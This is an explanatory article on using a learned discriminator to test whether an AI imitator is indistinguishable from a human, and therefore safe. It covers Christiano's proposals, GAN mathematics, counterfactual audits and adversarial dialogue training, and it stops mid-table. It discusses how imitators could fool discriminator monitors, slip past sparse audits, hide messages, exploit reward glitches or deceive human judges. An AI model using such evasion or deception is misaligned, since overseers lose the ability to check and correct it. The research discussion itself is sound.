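# Indistinguishability from human outputs, judged by a learned discriminator, as a test of AI safety

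## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Indistinguishability from human outputs is a proposed test of whether an AI system is safe to use. A system passes if a second system, trained to tell its outputs from a person's, can do no better than guess. Several writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend) proposed it in 2015 and 2016, drawing on a machine-learning technique from 2014.

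Suppose a system, the imitator, answers written questions, and a person, the reference human, answers questions of the same kind. The discriminator, a learned classifier, receives an unlabeled answer and estimates the probability that the person wrote it. Training corrects the discriminator using the true source of each answer, and adjusts the imitator to make its answers look more like the person's. If the imitator's answers run too long, the discriminator comes to rely on length, and the imitator's answers get shorter. The discriminator then needs another clue, perhaps a habit of hedging or a kind of mistake that the person never makes. The process stops when no clue remains and the discriminator gives every answer a probability of 50%. According to the proposal, the operators may then trust the imitator about as far as they would trust the reference human.

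An imitator is indistinguishable from humans only relative to a class of discriminators and a test distribution, which is the range of situations tested and how often each comes up. Much of the trouble with the idea comes from these two qualifications. It is worst for outputs that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test sample but so harmful that even one is too many. For anyone who would rely on the test, the main question is whether passing it is evidence about such outputs.

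### Why copying a human looked safe

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who blogged about what he called AI control, gave the argument its simplest form in *Against mimicry*. He described a "copycat" system that works out what its user would do and does the same. Its great merit is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user would not plot to take over the world from the machine's position, the machine will not do so either. Christiano also liked how short the argument is, since it rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them beforehand.

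He considered some obvious objections and thought them manageable. To clarify what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation, he asked the reader to picture the user controlling the machine remotely, sending commands in the same format as the machine's own outputs. The user will know things that the machine's sensors miss, but this only makes the user harder to predict, since the machine has to work from what it can sense. The user may also be bad at the task, as most people would be at steering a robot's joints by hand. In that case another AI system can help the user, and the machine copies the pair of them, which is why the reference human can be a person with AI tools. The machine's method doesn't have to look like "prediction" in a narrow sense. If the user would make a plan, a planning algorithm may be the best way to predict it.

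The other attraction was that the system would not be scored on its effects on the world. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, illustrates the problem with such scores. It describes a learner that is rewarded for points in a video game. If a glitch yields huge scores, the learner will exploit it and ignore the game, and a more capable learner is better at finding glitches. A system trained to copy humans has no such score to pursue. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano made the same observation about the adversarial version of copying. He noted that no participant, human or machine, gains anything from real-world results, only from the outcome of a guessing game, and that the human makes every decision about how to get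 the task done. He concluded that a "carefully engineered catastrophe" was much less likely, though he did not rule it out.

He thought the discriminator offered some further reassurance, but only if it could recognise catastrophic actions. The reference human is very unlikely to take such an action, so the discriminator can treat one as evidence that the machine produced it. Training then steers the imitator away from these actions, and the operators can also refuse any action that the discriminator rates as probably machine-made.

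Christiano also expected the failures of copying to be mild. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he wrote that such a system may well fall short of the wanted behaviour but is unlikely to end up with a goal hostile to its operators. He thought the difficulty with copying is getting good enough performance, whereas with most approaches to control it is keeping the system well behaved as it grows more capable. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that much ordinary machine learning already works by copying. Image recognisers copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy translators. He expected such methods to stop working well and be replaced by others before they became dangerous.

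The argument assumes that the reference human would not do the harmful thing in the machine's position, and that the imitator matches the human in the situation where the harm could occur. The remote-control picture helps with the first assumption. The second is a claim about training that Christiano did not make. In *Against mimicry*, he objected that a machine that cannot match a person exactly has to approximate. He thought the guarantee then disappears, because the machine's behavior depends on how it approximates.

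The wider claim that imitation is safe still has defenders. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten extinction are mistaken. They discuss supervised learning, which needs no discriminator, so their case is independent of the test described here.

### The adversarial network

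The copycat argument does not include a method for building a copycat. Training normally works by reducing the value of a loss function, which measures how badly the system is doing. For a temperature forecast, the loss can be the error in degrees, but nobody can write down a formula for how much an essay differs from what a particular person would write.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues found a way round this with the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Their key insight, according to *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, was to learn the loss function at the same time as everything else. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator (here, the imitator) turns random numbers into outputs. The discriminator assigns each output y a number D(y) between 0 and 1, the probability that y came from the real source, which here is the human. Both networks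 train on a single quantity:

V = E_human[log D(y)] + E_imitator[log(1 − D(y))]

E stands for an average, over the human's outputs in the first term and over the imitator's in the second. V is high when the discriminator gives high numbers to human outputs and low numbers to the imitator's. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the imitator to lower it. This is a minimax problem, in which the imitator minimizes the highest V the discriminator can reach.

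The best discriminator is easy to find. Hold the imitator fixed. A single output y contributes p_human(y) log D(y) + p_imitator(y) log(1 − D(y)) to V, where the two p's are the probabilities that the human and the imitator produce y. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p_human/D = p_imitator/(1 − D), and hence

D(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_imitator(y))

Bayes' rule gives the same result when both probabilities are known and the prior odds are even. Substituting this D into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and imitator distributions, which measures how far apart they are. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the imitator does best by reproducing the human's distribution exactly. D(y) is then 1/2 for every output.

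A question with two possible answers shows how this works.

| Answer | Human gives it | Imitator gives it | D | Best guess at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.57 | human |
| B | 20% | 40% | 0.33 | imitator |

If half the answers come from each source, a judge who follows the last column correctly identifies 80% of the human's answers and 40% of the imitator's, or 60% overall, which is the best any judge can do. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the human's and the imitator's probability of producing an output in the set. Here it is 20 percentage points. With an even split of answers, the best possible accuracy is always one half plus half that distance, which here is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

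Answer A looks more human than answer B, so training shifts the imitator towards A. If it overshoots and the imitator always answers A, D on A drops to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and D on B rises to 1, because only the human answers B. Training then pushes the imitator back towards B. It stops pushing either way only when the imitator answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, as the human does.

The test does not reward correctness. If B is a blunder that the person makes one time in five, the imitator has to make it one time in five too. The best judge scores 60% against a machine that always gives the right answer, the same as against the sloppy imitator in the table.

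The result assumes that the discriminator has access to both probabilities and that training reaches the optimum. Real discriminators have only samples. In question answering, the probabilities also depend on the question, so the discriminator needs the question as well as the answer. Otherwise, a fluent reply to a different question would pass. Training can also go wrong when one network becomes much better than the other. Christiano noted in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that experiments had already shown the need to keep the two roughly equal in performance.

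### Who proposed it, and when

The idea of training an imitator against a classifier predates the GAN. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published a method of apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. At each step, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's strategy from every strategy the machine has found so far, and the machine then searches for a new strategy that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but Christiano showed in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that it serves the same purpose as a GAN's discriminator. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he suggested trying the method with neural networks instead of their simpler classifier, perhaps on the board game Go, and said he knew of no such work.

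Christiano applied the technique to safety in 2015. Taylor and colleagues date *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the human also adapts to the machine, to 19 September of that year. *Against mimicry* is probably a little older, since the September post offers a way round the obstacle it describes. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives Medium as the original source of the posts. Copies appeared later on another site, Arbital. The Arbital copy of *How common is imitation?* is dated 4 February 2016, which would wrongly place Christiano after the next writer to take up the idea.

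The LessWrong user Houshalter posted *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* on 2 February 2016. One commenter answered with links to two of Christiano's posts. Another, evidently Christiano himself (he claimed the AI-control posts as his own), called the proposal a good idea "though it's not new". Houshalter had mentioned a parallel with GANs, and the reply was that the proposal and GANs were literally the same thing, apart from one extra requirement.

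Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, was working on related ideas. In 2015 she had proposed quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better actions in some trusted range instead of searching for the single best one. Her posts on imitation raised the objection that an imitator could hide messages in its outputs. Later in 2016 she was the first author of MIRI's agenda, which lists "robust human imitation" among eight research topics and credits Christiano with a strong influence on it. Taylor and her colleagues wanted a system to do what a trusted human would have done with some time to think. They warned that even this goal needs careful wording, since a system might score well on it by operating on the trusted human's brain to find out what that person would have done.

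In a brief paragraph on adversarial models, Taylor and colleagues describe a system A that is trained on a large collection of a person's past answers and must answer a new question as that person would. A second system B tries to tell whether A or the human wrote each answer, and A is trained to produce answers that B takes for human. Taylor and colleagues note that this could fail if B can follow grammar but not content. A would then learn only to write grammatical answers, and B would still do no better than chance.

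In their agenda as a whole, Taylor and colleagues sought guarantees that, past a certain point, the system makes no significant mistakes at all. An imitator at the exact optimum of the adversarial game would make only the mistakes its reference human makes, and just as often. They did not claim that training reaches that optimum. They also doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks such as designing a new jet engine, because a machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer and could find it easier to design the engine directly.

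### Houshalter's version

Houshalter's post is the plainest statement of the criterion as a way to make a very capable system's output safe. Houshalter worried that such a system could do harm through its output alone, by lying and manipulating, or conceivably through text that acts on a reader like hypnosis. Houshalter had earlier proposed limiting the machine to as little computing power as the task required, but a superintelligent machine might need very little to manipulate people. Houshalter really wanted a machine that solves problems the way a human would. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had suggested output that solves the problem and is also indistinguishable from a human's. His design involved simulating an entire brain and a complicated method for predicting the future without disturbing it, whereas Houshalter thought two AIs were enough.

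The first AI, the imitator, has two goals. It looks for a solution that is more likely than not to be correct, stopping when it finds one rather than searching for the best, and it tries to make the solution look like a human's work. The second AI, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a human produced the solution, assuming the solution is correct. Without this assumption, solving a problem that people rarely solve would itself reveal that the solution came from a machine. Houshalter's method was to train the discriminator only on correct solutions by humans.

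The discriminator gets more computing power than the imitator so that the imitator cannot trick it, though this conflicts somewhat with the need to keep the two evenly matched in training. The imitator is boxed, and its output can go only to a text terminal or the discriminator. Neither system has long-term aims, since the imitator answers the current question and the discriminator only makes predictions. The comparison does not have to take place every time, provided the imitator chooses its output as though it would. The imitator could also aim to match what somebody would write after a year's work on the problem, rather than what an average person would write in an afternoon.

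Houshalter mainly had in mind an oracle, a system that answers questions, which could write research papers on AI and on how to make it safe. A human judges whether an answer is good, and the imitator produces answers that the judge will probably like and that a human might have written. The second requirement is there because a machine that optimizes only for getting the judge to press a button marked "approve" can do so by deceiving the judge. If its answers must also pass for human, it has to leave out tricks that no human could manage, and the operators can throw away any output that the discriminator rates as very unlikely to be a person's.

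In the comments, Houshalter compared the discriminator to a human who has to tell tools made by chimpanzees from tools made by people posing as chimpanzees. The human would immediately reject a steel spear, and would also reject a sharp stone tied to a stick with a neat knot, because chimpanzees know nothing about knots. A stick with a roughly sharpened end would pass.

One commenter asked how the discriminator should have judged AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a professional at Go, if an AI had submitted it a year earlier. Houshalter replied that AlphaGo used no radically new methods and was well within human ability. That may be true, but no human had produced such a program at the time, so the discriminator would have had to judge what people *could* have done without a human sample for comparison. The GAN result doesn't guarantee that it could do this reliably.

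Christiano's reply addressed the same point. If humans sometimes solve the problem, the trainers can use the successful attempts as the human samples. They then don't need a separate goal of correctness, because an imitator that fails the task will not look like a human who succeeded. The technique will not give a good result if humans essentially never solve the problem. He preferred bootstrapping, in which the reference human works with AI assistants trained by imitation. He thought the biggest problem was that imitating a human may be harder than doing the task.

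Other commenters challenged the premise that humans are safe, pointing out that Hitler was human. Houshalter answered that the operators could pick a better reference human, and that reading an answer from an imitation Hitler would be like reading a letter from Hitler himself, who had no superhuman powers and could not have talked or engineered his way out of a box. A commenter objected that a person can start a war without superintelligence and give orders without leaving the box. Perfect imitation would limit the machine to what the reference human can do, which rules out the hypnotic text, but it would not protect against harm that the reference human is able and willing to cause.

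### How it differs from Turing's test

Houshalter called the discriminator's job "a sort of Turing test". In the game that Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator questions two hidden contestants, a human and a computer. According to a commenter under *The flawed Turing test* on LessWrong, the interrogator hopes to tell them apart by comparing their answers. The safety proposal keeps the comparison with a real human but changes most of the rest.

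In Turing's test, a person judges through conversation. A discriminator is a classifier trained on many labelled outputs, and its training continues as the imitator changes. It may detect differences that no human interrogator would notice, such as a slight excess of commas across thousands of answers, but it may also miss nonsense that any interrogator would catch. Turing's interrogator examines a finished machine, whereas the discriminator's score is used to train the imitator.

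Turing and Houshalter also draw different conclusions from a pass. Turing offered his game in place of the question whether machines can think, so a pass is evidence of the machine's abilities. Houshalter wanted a pass to show that the machine uses no strategy or power of persuasion beyond a human's, and compared the imitator to a chess master who plays just like an ordinary player and so does not win many games. A long, convincing conversation is decent evidence that a machine can converse. It is much harder to show by sampling that a machine will never use superhuman abilities, because even after a thousand harmless answers it might respond harmfully to a new question.

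## Setting up the game when the machine cannot match the human

Before any training starts, the people who set up the test decide much of what a pass will mean by choosing the reference human, what that person can see, and what tools that person may use. Paul Christiano found a harder problem, that the machine may be unable to do the job in any of the ways the human does it.

### Whose outputs, and made from what information

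In Christiano's copycat proposal, the reference human is the machine's user. A developer could instead pool the outputs of many people to get more data. But if one contributor in a thousand would sabotage the job, a perfect imitator of the pool would sabotage it one time in a thousand. With a single reference human, the operators at least know whose character they are relying on.

The remote-control picture in *Against mimicry* ensures that human and machine outputs share a format. Otherwise, a discriminator could separate them by format alone and would learn nothing about behavior.

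The person may have information that the machine lacks. Christiano was content for the machine to predict the person from its own sensor readings anyway. That works as a definition of the imitator's task, but it can make a pass misleading. Suppose the person runs a pump and can hear an alarm, while the machine has no microphone. The alarm sounds on half of all days, and on those days the person shuts the pump off. The machine can predict this no better than a coin flip, so it shuts the pump off on a random half of all days. A discriminator that reads only the machine's sensor log and the action taken can do no better than chance, so the imitator passes even though it leaves the pump running on half the days when the alarm sounds.

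A discriminator that had the alarm record as well would be right 75% of the time, and the operators would learn that something was wrong. They could also put the person in another room with only the machine's sensor feed. The person would then do the job worse, but the comparison would be fair, since a pass would mean that the imitator responds to the same information as the person does.

AI tools complicate the choice further. Christiano gives the example of a person helped by an AI that performs basic motions. Their joint output becomes the training data for another AI, which learns to string basic motions together into a complex task. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he suspected that demonstrators with such help could take imitators far beyond human ability, and he called this a big open question. But some of the reference human's behavior then comes from software. If the motion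 controller has a rare fault, that fault is in the "human" data, so the discriminator has no basis for penalizing an imitator that reproduces it. Nor can the fault be ruled out by arguing that a person would never do such a thing.

### The robot that imitates best by failing

A person with powerful tools is also harder to copy. Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that a machine can be superhuman in many respects and still be unable to match humans in others. He expected that most realistic systems could not mimic a person exactly in any rich domain, and he illustrated the possible consequences with a block-stacking robot.

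A person demonstrates how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't stack that fast. It can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, or knock them over in nearly the same way as the person does. Stacking slowly is the sensible choice, but Christiano claimed that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should knock the blocks over every time.

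In this example, the robot has to be slow because it lacks skill. A person operating its arm by remote control can stack quickly, but the robot's network is too small to learn how, it had too few demonstrations, or its training settled on a poor solution. If the motors were the limit, a person operating the same robot would be slow too, and the difficulty would disappear.

We can check the claim with simple arithmetic by comparing one robot that always fails with another that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5%. We assume that the robots' failures look exactly like the person's. The divergences below are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

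| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time | Closer to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that human and robot do the same thing in a trial | 5% | 0.25% | always fails |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | tie |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.59 | 0.66 | always fails |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of robot from human | 3.0 | infinite | always fails |

The two robots tie on total variation distance because each has only failures in common with the person. The person fails 5% of the time, so the two distributions can overlap by at most 5%, and any robot that fails at least that often reaches this maximum. Shown a single trial, the best possible discriminator is right 97.5% of the time against either robot. By this measure, constant failure does make the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the human, as Christiano had said, but the useful robot is equally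 hard to distinguish.

The tie breaks if the discriminator receives one human trial and one robot trial together and has to identify which is which. It then has to guess only when both trials are failures, which happens in 5% of pairs with the robot that always fails and 0.25% of pairs with the other robot. Its accuracy is therefore 97.5% against the first and about 99.9% against the second. Christiano's detailed description of the game uses this paired format, so his claim holds there without qualification.

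The Jensen–Shannon divergence matters most in practice, because an ideal generative adversarial network minimizes it. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, so both robots are far from the human, but the one that always fails is closer. More generally, if a robot fails a fraction q of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, the derivative of the divergence with respect to q is ½ log(q/(q + 0.05)). This is negative for every q, so the more often the robot fails, the closer it is to the human by this measure, all the way up to a 100% failure rate.

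The person never stacks slowly, so the best discriminator gives a slow stack zero probability of being human. The person fails 5% of the time, so the discriminator gives a failure a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + q), where q is the robot's failure rate. That is 50% if the robot fails as often as the person, and still almost 5% if the robot always fails. Because a failure always scores higher than a slow stack, training pushes the robot to knock the blocks over.

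The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the last row averages, over the robot's outputs, the logarithm of how much likelier the robot is than the person to produce each one. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that does so even once in a million trials has an infinite divergence. A robot that always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Averaging over the person's outputs instead gives an infinite divergence for every robot here, since none of them can stack in 3 seconds, so that version cannot rank them.

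The robot that always fails satisfies the copycat's guarantee that it never does anything the person wouldn't do, because the guarantee covers which actions the machine takes, not how often it takes them. The person makes the mistake 5% of the time, and the robot makes it every time. With blocks this is a nuisance. But suppose the reference human made a dangerous error once in ten thousand trials, and that error happened to be the only part of the human's behavior the machine could reproduce. The same pressure would then make the error routine. The imitator would fail the test, but operators who settled for the closest available match would end up with a worse machine than if they had never tried to imitate anyone.

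### Ways of scoring the imitation differently

The result also depends on what the discriminator is shown. If it is shown only whether the tower is standing at the end, the slow robot matches the person perfectly, and the robot that always fails is as far from the person as before. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (Taylor, under the username jessicat, 2016) proposes scoring rules that similarly focus on selected aspects of an imitation, because people sometimes care more about some aspects than others and copying every aspect is inefficient. For questions with a numerical answer, the score could combine the probability the imitator assigns to the human's actual answers with how well the moments of its answers (the average, for instance) match those of the human's.

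She herself cautioned that it is unclear whether such scoring is safe. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* warns that a machine that does part of a task differently from a human may be acting dangerously in that part. For example, a discriminator that checks only whether a tower is standing would also pass a robot that glued the blocks together or shoved someone aside to reach them.

A developer could keep the timing information and use a measure that treats a 10-second stack as closer to a 3-second stack than a collapse is. That works for blocks, where everyone agrees on the ranking. For essays or business plans, someone would have to specify in advance how bad each departure from the human's version is. Nobody can write that down, which is why the adversarial method was attractive.

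Christiano thought that the problem had no easy, principled solution within imitation. People want the robot to do something the demonstrator never does, so an exact guarantee against doing anything the user wouldn't do is undesirable. The obvious alternative is maximization. The machine could infer what outcomes the person wants and pursue them, or choose actions that a rater scores highly for reproducing the intended behavior. He regarded this as sensible and as the only approach that researchers really understood at the time. But he wanted to avoid some of the problems of maximization, so he thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

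### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, his fix is to keep the machine's abilities the same and have the human do the task in a way that the machine can copy.

Christiano compared imitation with approval-direction, in which a machine takes the actions that its overseer would rate most highly. He thought approval-direction suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the overseer, and imitation suited very powerful ones, which can imitate a person. A system that is strong in some respects and weak in others is a problem for both approaches, since it may be able to manipulate its user but unable to imitate them. He expected practical AI systems to be like this.

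The game has the three participants from the first section, whom Christiano calls Hugh (the reference human), Arthur (the imitator) and Eva (the discriminator). In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a fixed task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality and clarity, and Eva tries to tell which of them produced each output. The game doesn't need a formal rule for deciding whether a document is good and clear enough.

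The human must always complete the task, but within that constraint tries to get the discriminator to attribute the work to the machine. The imitator has no information about the task, and its only objective is to get its output attributed to the human. Christiano assumes that the discriminator learns well enough to distinguish success at the task from failure.

Applied to the blocks, the game could go like this, with the human repeating any trial that ends in a collapse:

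| Stage | Human | Imitator | What gives the machine away | Who adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stacks in 3 seconds | knocks the blocks over | the collapse | the imitator starts stacking slowly |
| 2 | stacks in 3 seconds | stacks in 10 seconds | the slowness | the human slows down |
| 3 | stacks in 10 seconds | stacks in 10 seconds | nothing | nobody |

Both of Christiano's changes are necessary. If the human stopped failing but kept working at full speed, the human and the robot would have no behavior in common. Every measure in the earlier table would take its worst value whatever the robot did, so training would not favor slow stacking over collapse. If the human slowed down but still failed 5% of the time, the robot would learn to fail 5% of the time too.

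The move from the first stage to the second also depends on how the discriminator generalizes, which is one place where Christiano's assumption about the discriminator matters. When neither player has ever stacked slowly, the formula for the best discriminator gives zero divided by zero for a slow stack, so it doesn't determine the score. The imitator benefits from stacking slowly only if the discriminator has learned that a standing tower suggests a human and applies this to slow stacks too.

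Training can also cycle. A discriminator that learns only from the imitator's latest strategy may forget an earlier one, and the imitator can then return to it. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which compares the proposal with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, recommends training the discriminator against every strategy so far, weighted equally, and rewarding it for being less predictable. Christiano noted that simple repeated procedures of this kind have strong mathematical guarantees.

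### Where the game can get stuck

The game ends when one of the participants cannot improve. If the discriminator cannot improve because it can no longer tell the human and the imitator apart, the procedure has worked. The human always completes the task and the discriminator can recognise a failure, so it would detect an imitator that often failed. An imitator it cannot detect must therefore be completing the task.

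If the discriminator can still tell the human and the machine apart, the two are deadlocked. Christiano describes this in terms of all the possible ways of completing the task, which the discriminator has divided into a set H that it attributes to the human and a set A that it attributes to the machine. The machine cannot find a way of completing the task that falls in H, and the human cannot find one that falls in A.

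He uses this to define what the procedure can teach. The "intersection" of the human and the imitator can achieve a task, relative to a given discriminator, if the discriminator cannot learn any division into H and A such that

- the human cannot learn to achieve the task by a means in A, and
- the imitator cannot learn to achieve it by a means in H.

The intersection can do only tasks that both parties can do, and it can be much weaker than either. If the human can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, both can cross a room, but the intersection cannot move at all. In the block example, the intersection can build the tower if the person can work slowly.

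Whether the human and the machine can produce indistinguishable behavior depends on the discriminator, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on the result. A discriminator that checks only whether somebody has reached the other side of the room would not distinguish the walker from the crawler. A less perceptive discriminator makes the intersection larger and the task easier to teach, because it ignores more of the machine's behavior. The developer can turn almost any deadlock into a pass by using a weaker discriminator, as long as it still recognises failure at the task. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the weaker discriminator overlooks, which cannot be learned from the result of the game.

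Christiano thought that a machine that cannot be taught a task this way probably cannot do it in a human-like way at all, so in one sense the procedure is the best anyone should hope for. He would add bootstrapping with AI assistants to reach the machine's full abilities.

### Why the human has to understand the discriminator

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator gives feedback only to the imitator. Here the human needs feedback too, because they can't avoid looking human without some idea of what the discriminator classifies as human.

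*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. The discriminator learns that whoever collects a star is human. The machine then spends its time trying to get stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano proposes that the human find the discriminator's rule and stop collecting stars. The discriminator then retrains and learns a different rule, and the human repeats the process.

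In simple cases the discriminator is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of stars collected, and the human may be able to read the rule directly from the weights. With anything more complex, the human could play and see what makes the discriminator classify the player as human. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* lists some options: detailed feedback that lets the human learn by trial and error, a transparent discriminator, or a discriminator that learns to explain its judgments. The order of play can also help. If the discriminator can predict how the human will approach the task, its model can be fixed first, and the human can then study that model rather than everything the discriminator might go on to learn.

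A person may still find it hard to behave like a machine. Christiano suggested having the person direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the detailed movements would look less distinctively human. He also suggested using gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, to search for a sequence of actions close to the human's own that fools the discriminator.

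The suggestion about gradient descent conflicts with the safety argument. Christiano wanted all the decisions about how to do the task to come from a person who wouldn't choose a catastrophe. If a search procedure adjusts the person's actions until a classifier gives the wrong answer, some of those decisions no longer come from the person. The search might also find changes that exploit a flaw in the classifier and that the person doesn't understand. Staying close to the person's original actions limits the damage, but a small change can still do harm, such as one altered digit in an engineer's instructions.

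Christiano also thought that something like meeting halfway already happens, because researchers tend to choose tasks their systems can perform and demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy. He was unsure whether making this process explicit would have practical benefits, but he saw a benefit for AI control, because people could then ask in advance how well the process would work as systems became more capable and human attention became more expensive.

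### Audits after training

Playing the full game for every action would take far too much human labor. For a deployed system, Christiano proposes playing it occasionally and having the imitator choose every action as though the game were about to happen. This is a form of what he calls counterfactual oversight.

The imitator receives enough data to infer its situation, including what its users want, and outputs an action x. Most of the time the system takes x. Sometimes it instead contacts a human overseer for an audit, either at random or because another system that checks for mistakes flags a possible one.

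1. The whole system pauses before taking x.
2. The human gets time to understand the situation, but does not see x.
3. The discriminator gets the same opportunity, also without seeing x. The human can question it to find out how it is likely to judge.
4. The human, with AI assistants if necessary, produces an alternative action x′. It should be what the human wants done in the situation, and it should look as though the machine had produced it.
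5. The discriminator receives both x and x′ and guesses which is which.

If the guess is right, the discriminator gets a payoff of 1 and the imitator gets −1. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. The imitator chooses x to maximize its expected payoff in that round, assuming the round takes place. When the discriminator is right with probability a, the imitator's expected payoff is 1 − 2a, which is −1 if the discriminator is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. The discriminator can always get an average of 0 by tossing a coin, so the imitator can expect at most 0 against a competent discriminator.

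The imitator commits to x before the random draw, so it cannot behave well only when an audit is coming. The audits are mainly meant to shape the imitator's choices and are a weak safeguard against any particular action. If the system audits one action in a hundred at random, a harmful action has a 99% chance of going ahead unless the mistake-finding system flags it.

### Christiano's case for safety, and his doubts

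Christiano's main safety claim is that no process in the scheme optimizes for any external consequence, "explicitly or implicitly". The audit's details support this claim better than his general description does, because they rule out most of the ways the imitator could win by interfering with the other players. The discriminator guesses before the system carries out x, so x cannot change the world in time to affect the result. The human does not see x, so x cannot influence the human's choice of x′. The imitator has no reason to act now to make a later round easier, because its payoff covers a single round. Only the discriminator reads x, so the one remaining way to cheat is to produce an output that causes the discriminator to make a mistake.

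Dropping any of these details would weaken the claim. If the payoff covered many rounds, for example, the imitator could gain by using its unaudited actions to influence the overseer. The argument also assumes that training produces a system that aims at its payoff in the current round, which the rules of the game cannot ensure.

His other claim is that the discriminator will attribute a catastrophic action to the machine if it can recognise one. Suppose the human would take an action once in a billion times and the imitator once in ten thousand. The best discriminator gives that action about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having come from the human, which is low enough for the operators to reject the action.

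Even if the discriminator would recognise a kind of catastrophe it has never seen, which a later section discusses, the payoffs raise a further difficulty. An imitator detected because it caused a disaster loses one point, the same as one detected because of an oddly placed comma. The pressure to avoid an action therefore depends on how often the action exposes the machine, not on how much harm it does.

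Christiano presented the scheme as a partial solution. He wrote that it had "many clear challenges", some of which researchers could already study with generative adversarial networks, while others came from the human's unusual role. He was less sure of the bootstrapping here than in approval-directed systems, because he thought it was conceptually similar but somewhat subtler. He still thought the proposal should make people more optimistic about finding something that works, and less worried that flexibility and safety are fundamentally in conflict. Imitating someone can be harder than doing the task, but in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he wrote that he didn't expect this problem to become radically more difficult as AI systems improved.

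## Training an imitator to write: a discriminator or next-word prediction

Christiano's game assumes that the imitator can learn from the discriminator's verdicts. With images this is straightforward. An image is a grid of numbers, so calculus shows how to adjust each pixel to make the image look more real, and that correction passes back into the imitator's network. This doesn't work for text, because the imitator picks each word from a fixed list, and there is no word a small step from "cat" towards "dog". The discriminator can judge the finished sentence, but calculus can't turn that judgment into a correction that passes back through the choice of words.

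A developer can get round this in two ways. One is to treat the discriminator's verdict as a reward and train the imitator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The other is to drop the discriminator and train the imitator to predict the next word of human text. Before each word, the imitator assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the human wrote. The losses over a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so statisticians call the method maximum-likelihood training. Next-word prediction became the more common method, and developers of large language models use it for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

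### A chatbot trained to pass for human

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, took the reinforcement-learning route. They wanted a chatbot whose replies nobody could tell from a person's, and they compared their discriminator to Turing's interrogator. The imitator was a neural network that read the last two lines of a conversation and wrote a reply word by word. The discriminator read the conversation with the reply and estimated the probability that a human wrote it. Li and colleagues first pretrained both networks, the imitator by next-word prediction on film and television subtitles. Then they repeated this loop:

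1. Take a real exchange and have the imitator write its own reply to the same lines. Train the discriminator to label the real reply human and the other one machine. Do this five times.
2. Take another exchange, have the imitator reply, and record the discriminator's probability Q that the reply is human.
3. Subtract a baseline b, which is a third network's estimate of the reward to expect at this point. If Q is above b, adjust the imitator to make every word of its reply more probable. If Q is below b, make every word less probable.
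4. Train the imitator on the human's reply by next-word prediction.

Step 3 uses REINFORCE, which changes the imitator's parameters in proportion to (Q − b) times the gradient of the log probability the imitator assigned to its own reply. This doesn't require differentiating through the discriminator, so it works even though words are discrete.

The discriminator's signal is crude because one score covers the whole reply. Li and colleagues give the example of the question "what's your name", to which the human answers "I am John" and the machine "I don't know". A low reward penalizes "I" as much as "don't", although "I" was a fine way to start. Their improved version estimates a reward after every word. To score the fragment "I don't", it completes the reply five times and averages the discriminator's scores, so a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. They also tried a discriminator that scores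 fragments directly, which was faster but less accurate.

Without step 4, training broke down after a few hours. If the imitator wrote badly for a while, the discriminator recognised all its replies as machine-written. The imitator then learned only that its replies were bad, and it had almost no chance of producing a good one by random sampling. Step 4 addresses this by showing it a good reply. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this step is ordinary likelihood training, so their system depended on the rival method both before and during adversarial training.

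They evaluated the result with a separately trained discriminator and reported how often it was wrong, where 50% would be a pass. They also used a second classifier to distinguish the machine's replies from human lines picked at random from other conversations. Low accuracy on this second test means the replies have little to do with what the other person said.

| System | First discriminator wrong | Second classifier right |
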